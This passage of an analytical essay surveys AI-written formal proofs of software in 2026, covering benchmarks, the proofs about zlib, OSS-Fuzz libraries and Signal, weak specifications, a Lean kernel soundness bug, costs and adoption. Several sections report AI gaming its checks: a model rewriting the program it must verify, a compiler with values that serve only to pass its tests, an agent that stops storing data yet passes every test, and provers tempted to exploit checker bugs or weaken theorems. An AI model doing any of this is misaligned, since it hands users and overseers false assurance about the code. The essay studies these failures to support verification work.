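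Its designers worked on theorems from seL4. General-purpose models could tell that a theorem came from seL4, but they misused a command called wp, which works backwards from a postcondition as Hoare's assignment rule does. The models lacked familiarity with how seL4 proofs are written rather than mathematical ability, so the designers trained a model on such proofs.

A prover also has to stop the model from changing the program it is meant to verify. A model asked to add invariants to the division program, for example, could replace the program with three lines that set x, q and r to 0, which satisfies the postcondition whenever y is positive. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) rejects any change to the program. It also removes unnecessary invariants and gives the model general hints about proof strategy.

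### What the benchmarks measured

In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (March 2025), researchers at the programming-tools company JetBrains tested language models on Dafny, Nagini (which verifies Python programs) and Verus (which verifies Rust programs). The day after Kleppmann published his forecast, the programmer Willison (2025) linked the study to it and described the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as promising.

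Later tests gave models harder tasks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested models on "vericoding", which means writing both a program and a proof from a formal specification. It also tested them on DafnyBench, an easier benchmark in which the program already exists and the model only has to add the annotations that the verifier needs. The table combines these results with those of Banerjee and colleagues.

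| Task | Who or what solved it | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate a Dafny program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 70% |
| Annotate a Dafny program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86% |
| Annotate a Dafny program | Claude Opus alone | 89% |
| Annotate a Dafny program | At least one of several models | 97% |
| Write a program and proof in Dafny | Models in the vericoding study | 82% |
| Write a program and proof in Verus | Models in the vericoding study | 44% |
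| Write a program and proof in Lean | Models in the vericoding study | 27% |

Dafny probably did best because its solver finds most of the small proof steps, whereas a Lean proof has to spell out more of them. Easier problems don't fully explain the difference, since on the same 157 tasks, at least one model solved 87 percent in Dafny and 47 percent in Verus. Adding an English description did not help, and in Verus the share fell to 38 percent.

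The 157 tasks came from VERINA, one of several benchmarks that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) compares. VERINA covers writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. CLEVER is a curated set of verified-programming problems, also in Lean. Dalek Bench requires a model to complete or repair proofs inside an existing project. This is closer to what engineers do, because the proofs have to fit definitions that other people chose.

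Most of these tasks concern short programs, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would ask whether the results scale up. If a system needs 100 lemmas and a prover has an independent 97 percent chance of proving each, it has only about a 5 percent chance of proving them all. But on average it leaves only three for a person to prove, which is much less work than proving all 100. Whether a score of 97 percent counts as automation therefore depends on whether an expert is available to finish the proofs.

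*PROMISE* (2026) tested provers on a large system, using 223 theorems from the seL4 proofs, including some about invariants, access control and information flow. A theorem counted as solved only if Isabelle could rebuild the whole surrounding theory with the new proof in place, which is a strict standard for individual proofs. But people had already stated the theorems, chosen the invariants and proved the supporting lemmas, so a high score would not mean that an AI could have verified seL4 from scratch.

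### Real software in 2026

The first premise was already doing well on short programs when Kleppmann published it. In 2026 researchers reported results on software that people use.

De Moura described the first in February. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the original library's tests. Claude then proved that compressing data smaller than 1 gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original, at every compression level. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof. Claude had no special training in proof and received little human guidance.

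A program that stored data without compressing it could also satisfy this theorem. The proof covered the new Lean program, not the C library that computers run. Claude soon proved, in October, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

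In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026) reported another comparison of time with and without AI, for a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. The checker enforces rules about references to data, as Rust's does. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it, a speedup of four or five times. The people who did the work made the estimate, but the speedup is one of the few figures that compare human time with human time.

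By far the largest project appeared on 22 October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, chose the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. These libraries already had short test programs that pass them any block of bytes, so that a fuzzer can try many blocks and wait for a crash.

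The researchers turned the tests into theorems. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not cover them all. Nobody had to write a specification from scratch, because the tests already contained one.

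The proofs came to 180 million lines of Rocq (OpenNET; Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), much less than the billion that Keles mentioned. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. This is very wasteful by human standards, since the seL4 team needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. But a proof's length matters much less when nobody has to write or read it.

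Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One error was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Fuzzing had covered these libraries for years, so the findings are strong evidence that proof can catch errors that fuzzing misses.

However, the theorems cover only what the test programs exercise and do not establish that a library gives the right answers. They also hold only within a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are much harder to model. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) announced what the company Zellic believed was the first published proof to cover a complete x86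 Linux program from start to finish. Zellic relied on both AI models and expert guidance.

### Signal

The messaging app Signal is a good test of progress, because people described the same goal several times within about a year. By October 2025, the company Cryspen had proved properties of the core of one new part of Signal's encryption. The proofs ran automatically whenever Signal's engineers changed the code, and flagged changes that broke an expected invariant. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away".

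On 21 April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean organisation announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation divide the work into stages. The first proves security properties of the abstract protocols and, in parallel, translates individual Rust functions into Lean and verifies them. The second connects the protocols to the functions. The last covers how the app manages sessions and how the protocols work together.

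On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that this took four weeks and that DeepMind compared it with work that had taken expert teams years. Human experts decided what to prove and had to review only about 1 percent of the code. The announcement's summary mentions over three million lines of Lean, while Schock reports over six million. If the 1 percent refers to six million lines of Lean, people still had to review about 60,000 lines, nearly a third of the length of the 2009 seL4 proof.

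As a control, DeepMind reintroduced two old, fixed bugs into a separate copy of the code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, and Signal's engineers had already found both. But the control rules out the worst possibility, that the system would produce a proof of security for any code.

*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DeepMind proved selected guarantees for a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one sessions and messages, but not for the whole library. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, suggests a broader result. Cryspen's remark about the full codebase therefore still held in November 2026, but the remaining work had shrunk much faster than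 earlier projects would have suggested.

### What a proof costs now

A rough calculation suggests that the proof text itself may cost little. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a line of proof might take 20 tokens. If a model wrote all 180 million lines of the library proofs at an assumed $25 per million tokens, the bill would be $90,000, or a little under $400 for each of the 239 test programs. Failed attempts could easily multiply this by ten, though scripts may have generated many of the lines for almost nothing. Even $4,000 per program would pay for only four days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day, enough to verify about eight lines of C at seL4's rate of half a person-day per line.

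These figures don't include the human work. Researchers had to build the models of the processor and of Linux, and Anthropic and Theorem between them had some of the world's leading specialists. Much of that work is reusable, so a second project should need less of it, but a company without such specialists would still struggle to start.

Incomplete proofs are also becoming useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise part of the company's own code in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find errors, but they say it does not show that the code is correct, because nobody had established that the formal models matched it. IBM used Z for the same purpose in the 1980s, with far more effort.

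Some companies are making proof part of normal development for certain kinds of code. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how Microsoft writes new cryptographic routines in Rust and verifies them in Lean. SymCrypt supplies cryptography to Windows and Azure, so many millions of people will depend on these proofs. Cryptographic routines are short and have published standards, and proving such code correct was already worth the effort before AI.

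The first premise has therefore held up very well. Proofs of narrow properties, and of some full specifications, became much cheaper within a year of the forecast. The "fully automated" process Kleppmann forecast has not yet arrived, since experts chose the theorems and supervised the work in nearly all of these projects. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, 2026) describes a workflow that starts from only a description of an algorithm. Models then help write the specification and the program, find the invariants and make the program faster, but the workflow is for people who already know Dafny.

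### What the new mathematics implies for programs

Cook's estimate of the time saved is much larger than Lean FRO's. In 2005 the logicians Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. Cook supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, so by this reckoning a person would need 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours, which is about 7,800 times faster.

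The comparison sets 132,800 hours of human work against 17 hours of elapsed time, during which an unknown number of AI agents worked in parallel, so the saving in money may be quite different. The factor of 20 is also a guess. Without it the ratio falls to about 400, which is still very large. The true saving for software is probably somewhere between the Move project's four or five times and Cook's figure, and it depends heavily on how much of the work is proof and how much is deciding what to prove.

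Program proofs are in one way easier for AI than mathematical proofs. They are long and shallow, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained, which suits a machine that can try thousands of steps and check each one. If AI can formalise a 166-page argument about fluids, length is unlikely to stop it from completing a proof about a compression library.

Programs are harder to verify than mathematical proofs for other reasons too. Mathematicians agreed on what the Navier–Stokes question meant long before anybody answered it, but a programmer needs a new specification for each program. A proof about a program also needs a model of the language or processor. Mathematicians working in Lean can draw on Mathlib, a library that had over 200,000 theorems by February 2026, and Lean FRO's slides present a newer library, CSLib, as the start of something similar for computer science. Unlike a theorem, a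 program keeps changing, so its proof may need to be redone.

Even in mathematics, not every result comes with a formal proof yet. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. Because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a checker catches, OpenAI has withdrawn three of the roughly 400 papers that lacked Lean code.

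Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, so checking one does not establish that the other is sound. This matters to mathematicians because they want to understand the written argument. It matters less for software, because the users of a compression library have no written argument to understand. They need the formal model to match the program, and Anthropic and DeepMind made that easier by reasoning about the compiled machine code instead of an AI's translation of the source.

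### Whether AI-written code needs proof

Kleppmann's second premise combines the claim that people cannot review all the code AI writes with the claim that proof should replace their review.

The first is plausible but hard to measure. In February 2026 de Moura reported that AI was writing 25 to 30 percent of new code at Google and Microsoft. If people there still wrote as much code as before, a 30 percent share would give reviewers only about 43 percent more to read. But the volume could grow much faster. If AI multiplied the amount of code by ten, as Keles supposes for software worldwide, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need ten hours a day to read it all. De Moura also points out that people stop reviewing carefully once AI's code is good enough most of the time.

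De Moura gives a good reason not to rely on tests alone. Anthropic used parallel AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could build several large programs, including Linux, but he writes that it also contained fixed values that served only to pass its tests. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. Hoare trusted tests as a measure of the programmer's care, but they don't measure care when an AI optimises for a fixed set of them.

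A theorem that stored data can always be read back would have stopped the database agent. Lorica and de Moura think such theorems could even speed up AI programming. An agent could try many faster versions of a program and keep only those it can prove equivalent to the original, so people would not have to review each attempt. A slow, obviously correct program could serve as the specification, as Amazon's old authorization engine did for the new one.

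But the second claim, that AI-written code needs proof, repeats the error of those who predicted that software would collapse. It assumes that the amount of code will grow but no method except proof will improve. Companies already use huge amounts of AI-written code with hardly any proofs, and AI also improves the competing methods. In December 2025 the engineer Benjamin Congdon recalled a prediction from late 2022 that programmers would move from writing code to writing tests and specifications. But he wrote that tests were among the first tasks he was comfortable handing to AI.

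De Moura also wrote that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests, and that newer and larger models did not do much better. This is a reason for more checking of some kind, but it is a reason for proof in particular only if better tests, AI reviewers and safer languages could not remove most of those faults with less effort.

Congdon's proposal is more modest than Kleppmann's. A team would describe its system in English and have AI turn the description into several TLA+ models. The team would use the models to identify the components that the whole system's correctness depends on, and would prove only those. AI would check the other components against the models without a proof. Amazon already does something similar. Proof would become a regular part of programming but would not replace review in the way Kleppmann described.

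### The demand from AI-found vulnerabilities

The strongest new argument for proof is that attackers use AI to find errors, including errors in code that people wrote. Kleppmann had not mentioned attackers, but Anthropic's researchers write in their October article that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that standard defences are no longer sufficient. Keles agrees that the growing risk of attacks is making verification more valuable.

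The hundreds of errors that Claude found in the OSS-Fuzz libraries support this argument. Attackers with a comparable model could have found the same errors and would not have reported them.

A larger number of known errors does not by itself make proof worthwhile. If attackers exploit only a small share of them, a company that quickly patches the exploited ones can treat the rest as Hoare treated rare errors. But if that share stays the same while AI doubles the number of known errors, attackers will exploit twice as many.

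Proof is especially useful when AI makes bugs easier to find. In Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, needs to find only one bug that Brian, the defender, has missed, and AI helps Paddy at least as much as it helps Brian. A proof that a library has no memory errors leaves none for Paddy to find, within the limits of the proof's model. Such proofs are most valuable for software that handles data from strangers, such as the file-reading libraries in OSS-Fuzz, and much less valuable for a company's internal payroll program.

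Demand also depends on who pays. Volunteers maintain many open-source libraries, and companies that use them for free have had little reason to pay for proofs. Anthropic and Theorem did the proof work for 123 of these libraries, much as Microsoft once wrote specifications for other companies' drivers. Anthropic gains publicity for Claude, so its spending is not evidence of what the libraries' users would pay.

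The need for repairs may also limit the benefit. Nobody can prove that a program never crashes until somebody fixes the errors that make it crash. Claude can draft a fix and prove that the repaired library no longer crashes, but users remain exposed until a maintainer accepts the change and they install the new version.

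## 2026: specifications, proof checkers, upkeep and adoption once proofs are cheap

AI has made writing the proof the easy part of verification, at least for narrow properties. A company that wants verified software still needs the right theorem, a checker it can trust, and a way to keep the proof valid as the program changes. It also has to decide whether verification is better than using the same AI to test the program.

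### Correct proofs of weak specifications

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that returns the largest number in a list, along with a proof that it works. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives the example of a postcondition that only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and a verifier will accept the proof. Here are four possible postconditions and, for the list [5, 3, 7], which of the outputs 0, 5, 7 and 9 satisfy each one.

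| Postcondition | Outputs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | 0, 5, 7, 9 |
| The result is in the list | 5, 7 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 7, 9 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | 7 |

Only the last postcondition forces the right answer. No program can satisfy it for an empty list, so the specification also needs a precondition that the list is not empty. A precondition can also be wrong. If no input can meet it, every program satisfies the Hoare triple.

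Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that made this mistake on the benchmark FaithformBench. The model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false claim became provable.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs have such specifications. They rebuilt another group's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved that the program finishes and avoids errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not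 that it gives the right answer.

Most of the programs gave the right answer, since 92.6 percent of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The original method used tests to check the answers, so the 99.1 percent figure is not the share of programs proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues then tried a system of their own, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 percent and 14.8 percent of the fully verified programs failed tests that the model had not seen. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves, but weak specifications are a likely cause. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the harder set, only 535, or 41 percent, also passed checks on the specification, such as whether its postcondition rules out wrong answers.

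A model can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested the specifications models write for incorrect programs, where a good specification should make verification fail. Only about a quarter of these programs received a specification that was valid and matched the requirement. This estimate is conservative because it counts inconclusive cases as failures, and these made up 42 percent of the valid specifications for GPT-5.5. When a specification let an incorrect program through, it was usually because the model had followed the faulty code, and less often because the specification was merely too weak.

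De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that a program and its specification are seldom independent. This objection was weak when a person wrote both, but it is much stronger when a model writes the specification by reading the code.

Tolmach and Klaus cite similar results for other kinds of formal writing. Of one AI agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the model from the paper that had introduced the method. That TLA+ model passed every check but had little to do with the database. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

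These rates are for models working with little or no expert help. In the Signal project and the proofs about open-source libraries, experts chose or supervised the theorems, so their error rates are probably far lower.

### Who writes the specification

Kleppmann argued that writing a specification, though still difficult, is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 project supports his claim, since its proof took far longer than its design and programming. But the team revised its specifications hundreds of times while checking the design, so some of the proof effort went into getting the specifications right.

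The comparison with handwritten proof also matters less now that machines write proofs. A programmer who would otherwise write only tests has to think the specification is worth writing. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the decisions involved in specifying a queue that several programs use at once, such as whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another program can interrupt. The programmer has to make these decisions even without a specification, but can then make them vaguely or without noticing.

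The best reply from those who expect wide adoption is that many specifications already exist in some other form, such as the tests that Anthropic and Theorem turned into theorems, or older versions of programs. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

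People can also test a specification before proving anything. Checking the four postconditions in the table against four outputs takes seconds and exposes the three weak ones. Vempaty and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a share of verified programs also report the result of such a check. These checks work well for programs with clear right and wrong answers, but they don't help much with requirements that nobody has thought of, because nobody will write tests for those either.

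### A false proof that Lean accepted

Kleppmann's forecast also relied on the proof checker to make up for the unreliability of language models. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) put this more strongly in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, writing in May that Lean's kernel checks every proof, so "AI output cannot compromise soundness". A proof system is sound if it never proves a false statement.

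On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and nobody has found an exception. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a separately written checker called nanoda.

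de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the fault. Lean lets people define new types of data from existing ones, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this kind of definition by generating a simpler, auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Somebody could therefore put nonsense there and derive a contradiction.

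In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. So until the fix, Lean would have accepted a proof that Hoare's division program never stops when x is 17 and y is 5, even though it stops after three passes.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The nanoda checker did not have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

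More errors followed, many of them found with AI. Lean (2026) had already released a fix on 22 July for a less serious error that a researcher had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a specialised AI to find several others in the kernel, and nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited them. But Lean's (2026) release notes of 21 August describe an error that let a false proof through both checkers. Programs that implement the same logic can share a mistake, so they are not fully independent.

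On 30 July, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, had questioned the value of second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Selsam's examples soon weakened that point, though they came from a deliberate search for errors and not from a theorem that anyone had believed. Paulson's criticism of Lean's kernel holds up better. It contains complicated rules for defining data types, whereas Isabelle derives such definitions outside its kernel from a few basic axioms. This takes more work, but a mistake in the derivation cannot make the system unsound. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

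In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassured readers about Lean's logic by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into this kind of logic, and how to translate a version of the logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect to find one there. This is a good reason to trust the logic, but the July bug was in the program that implements it.

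So it is not literally true that a bad proof cannot get past the checker. An honest mistake is still very unlikely to get through, because exploiting the July bug meant bypassing Lean's normal input and sending the kernel a specially built definition. But a prover rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to look for such inputs. Hoare's argument that rare errors do little harm fails here, as it does against hackers. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless explicitly asked to (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). That is reassuring about current models, but coding agents have already cheated on tests.

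The best reply is to verify the checkers. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's latest version included con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. It executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, so an error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both versions. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

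The proof about con-leche relies partly on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Even so, it gives much stronger protection than people had in July. Bugs in a checker are also easy to recover from, because anyone can run old proofs through the corrected version. Rechecking gets harder as proofs grow, and De Moura wrote that the current approach cannot handle the billion-line libraries that some people are proposing.

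### Four questions about a machine-checked proof

On the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He had AI-written mathematics in mind, but a customer buying verified software could ask the same questions.

1. **Does the Lean statement match the claim?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code for around 38 does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.
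2. **Does the code compile?** Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes. He also recommends running AI-written code where it can't delete files.
3. **Which axioms does the proof use?** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A model could cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom on which a proof depends.
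4. **Does a second kernel accept it?** This protects against errors like the one in July.

Checking the theorem's statement takes the most human effort. A Lean expert can usually judge a short theorem quickly, but its meaning may depend on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Proofs about programs have the same problem, because their theorems depend on models of a processor or a programming language.

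Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website put the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small site checking itself, but it suggests that people should worry less about faulty checkers than about exaggerated descriptions of what a proof covers. Keles similarly wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the verified properties instead.

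### When the code changes

Proofs can also break when nobody has edited them. At Artificial Wasteland, two of the 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in the other files had come to depend on an additional axiom, because Lean's library had changed and the same line of text produced a different proof. The site's owner fixed both problems, but a company with thousands of proofs would need to plan for such repairs.

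Proofs about compiled code are especially easy to break, because a new version of the compiler can produce different machine instructions from the same source, and the old proof then no longer applies. AI could write a new proof each time instead of repairing the old one. Anthropic produced its proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, and most programs need much less time. At a generous estimate of $4,000 for a program of the size Anthropic and Theorem verified, a new proof every month would cost $48,000 a year. A large company could easily afford this, but few volunteer maintainers could.

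Whether cheap proofs are worth having may depend on the cost of upkeep. In the earlier illustration, a 10,000-line component cost $1 million for the specification, $5 million for the proof and $5 million for ten years of repairs.

| What AI makes cheaper | Total cost | Loss that proof must avoid if the developer bears 40% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $11 million | $27.5 million |
| The proof, which becomes free | $6 million | $15 million |
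| The proof, and nine tenths of the repairs | $1.5 million | $3.75 million |

If the proof is free, the total cost falls by less than half. If AI also does most of the repairs, the cost falls by 86 percent, and the specification accounts for two thirds of what remains.

Whether AI can do most of the repairs depends on why the proof broke. If programmers have only made a compression library faster, its main theorem stays the same. AI can search for a new proof and the checker can verify it, so such repairs should come to require very little work.

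When programmers deliberately change what a program does, somebody has to change the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing the proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug. Tools can forbid the agent to edit the specification, but then a person has to edit it. AI could probably now do most of a year-long proof repair like seL4's much faster. But published reports of AI proofs mostly describe writing them once, so there is little direct evidence about maintaining them for several years.

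Breitner and his colleagues offer an early example of proof repair. As Lean's developers simplify the official kernel, Breitner makes each change in con-leche too and patches its proof. This shows that repair is feasible for a small program under a leading specialist's supervision, but not that an ordinary team could manage it.

### The case for testing instead

Better AI also improves testing. Keles argues that people can check the result of a test more easily than a proof. A tester who finds a bug can share an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can run the program on it. A proof covers every input, but it depends on definitions and models that few people can judge, and a mistake in any of them may make it worthless.

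AI can also find errors without a formal specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about its behavior, usually without crashing. The simplest methods worked best. Proving that a program never crashes would not rule out most of these bugs, and proving their absence would require somebody to write the rules down.

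Verified programs still need tests. In March, de Moura described the new Lean version of the zlib compression library as "Not tested. Proved." The following month, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* (2026) reported that a fuzzer had found two errors in the software around the proof. One was in the library's code for opening archive files, which used a length stated in the file without checking it, so a false length could make the program fail.

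The other error was in Lean's own runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program. A 156-byte file gave its data size as the largest number that fits in 64 bits. When Lean added a little space for bookkeeping, the total wrapped round to 23, so Lean reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read in far more data than would fit. The compression theorem was still correct, since it did not cover either piece of code. The 2017 study of verified distributed systems had also found errors in code that the proofs did not cover.

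Formal proof can expose bugs that AI review and testing miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company's formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed on a high-effort setting. The company chose the examples and wanted to promote its methods, but Claude's proofs about open-source libraries also revealed hundreds of errors that remained after years of fuzzing. Tests are also weaker evidence that a program is correct when an AI has written the program to pass them.

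Testing and proof prevent some of the same losses, so better testing leaves less for proof to save. Suppose AI-assisted testing halves the $20 million of expected losses that remained after reviews and tests in the earlier illustration. Proof that prevents 95 percent of the remainder saves $9.5 million, and a developer who bears 40 percent of the losses gains $3.8 million of that. This is less than the $6 million that verification costs if only the proof becomes free, but more than the $1.5 million it costs if AI also does most of the repairs. Proof can therefore still be worthwhile when testing improves, but it depends more on cheap upkeep.

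### Who uses proof in 2026

Lean FRO reported in June that Lean's extensions for two families of code editor had more than 250,000 unique installations and that over 9,000 GitHub projects depended on Lean. VS Code accounted for 143,000 of those installations, up by more than half from the more than 90,000 that de Moura reported at the end of 2025.

This is fast growth from a small base, and the total still equals only about 1 percent of the world's programmers. Some people also install both extensions, and some never write a proof. Lean FRO names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users, but all three were using formal methods long before AI could write proofs.

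New companies are also selling verification. Fonseca mentions SF-Tensor, which is formalising a language for Nvidia's graphics chips so that it can prove programs for them correct, and &Truth, which plans to prove AI-generated software correct with Lean. Their existence suggests that founders and investors expect customers, as Charter Technologies did when it marketed VIPER. In November, Fedorin agreed in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (2026) with those who say that programmers need a mainstream language built for verification. If so, Lean, Dafny and their rivals have not yet filled that role.

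None of these figures comes from a survey of ordinary software teams, so they cannot show what share of teams has tried an AI prover, how many kept using it, or whether anyone runs proofs on a typical business application.

A programmer can benefit from proof without using a proof tool. Anyone who opens a web page in Firefox already relies on verified cryptography, and a proof about a popular library protects every application that includes the corrected version. A few specialists with AI could verify much of the code that other software depends on while most programmers continue to write tests. Installation figures for proof tools would then understate the effect of proof. Measuring that effect would require sampling deployed applications and counting how much of the code they run has a current proof, and recording what those proofs establish.
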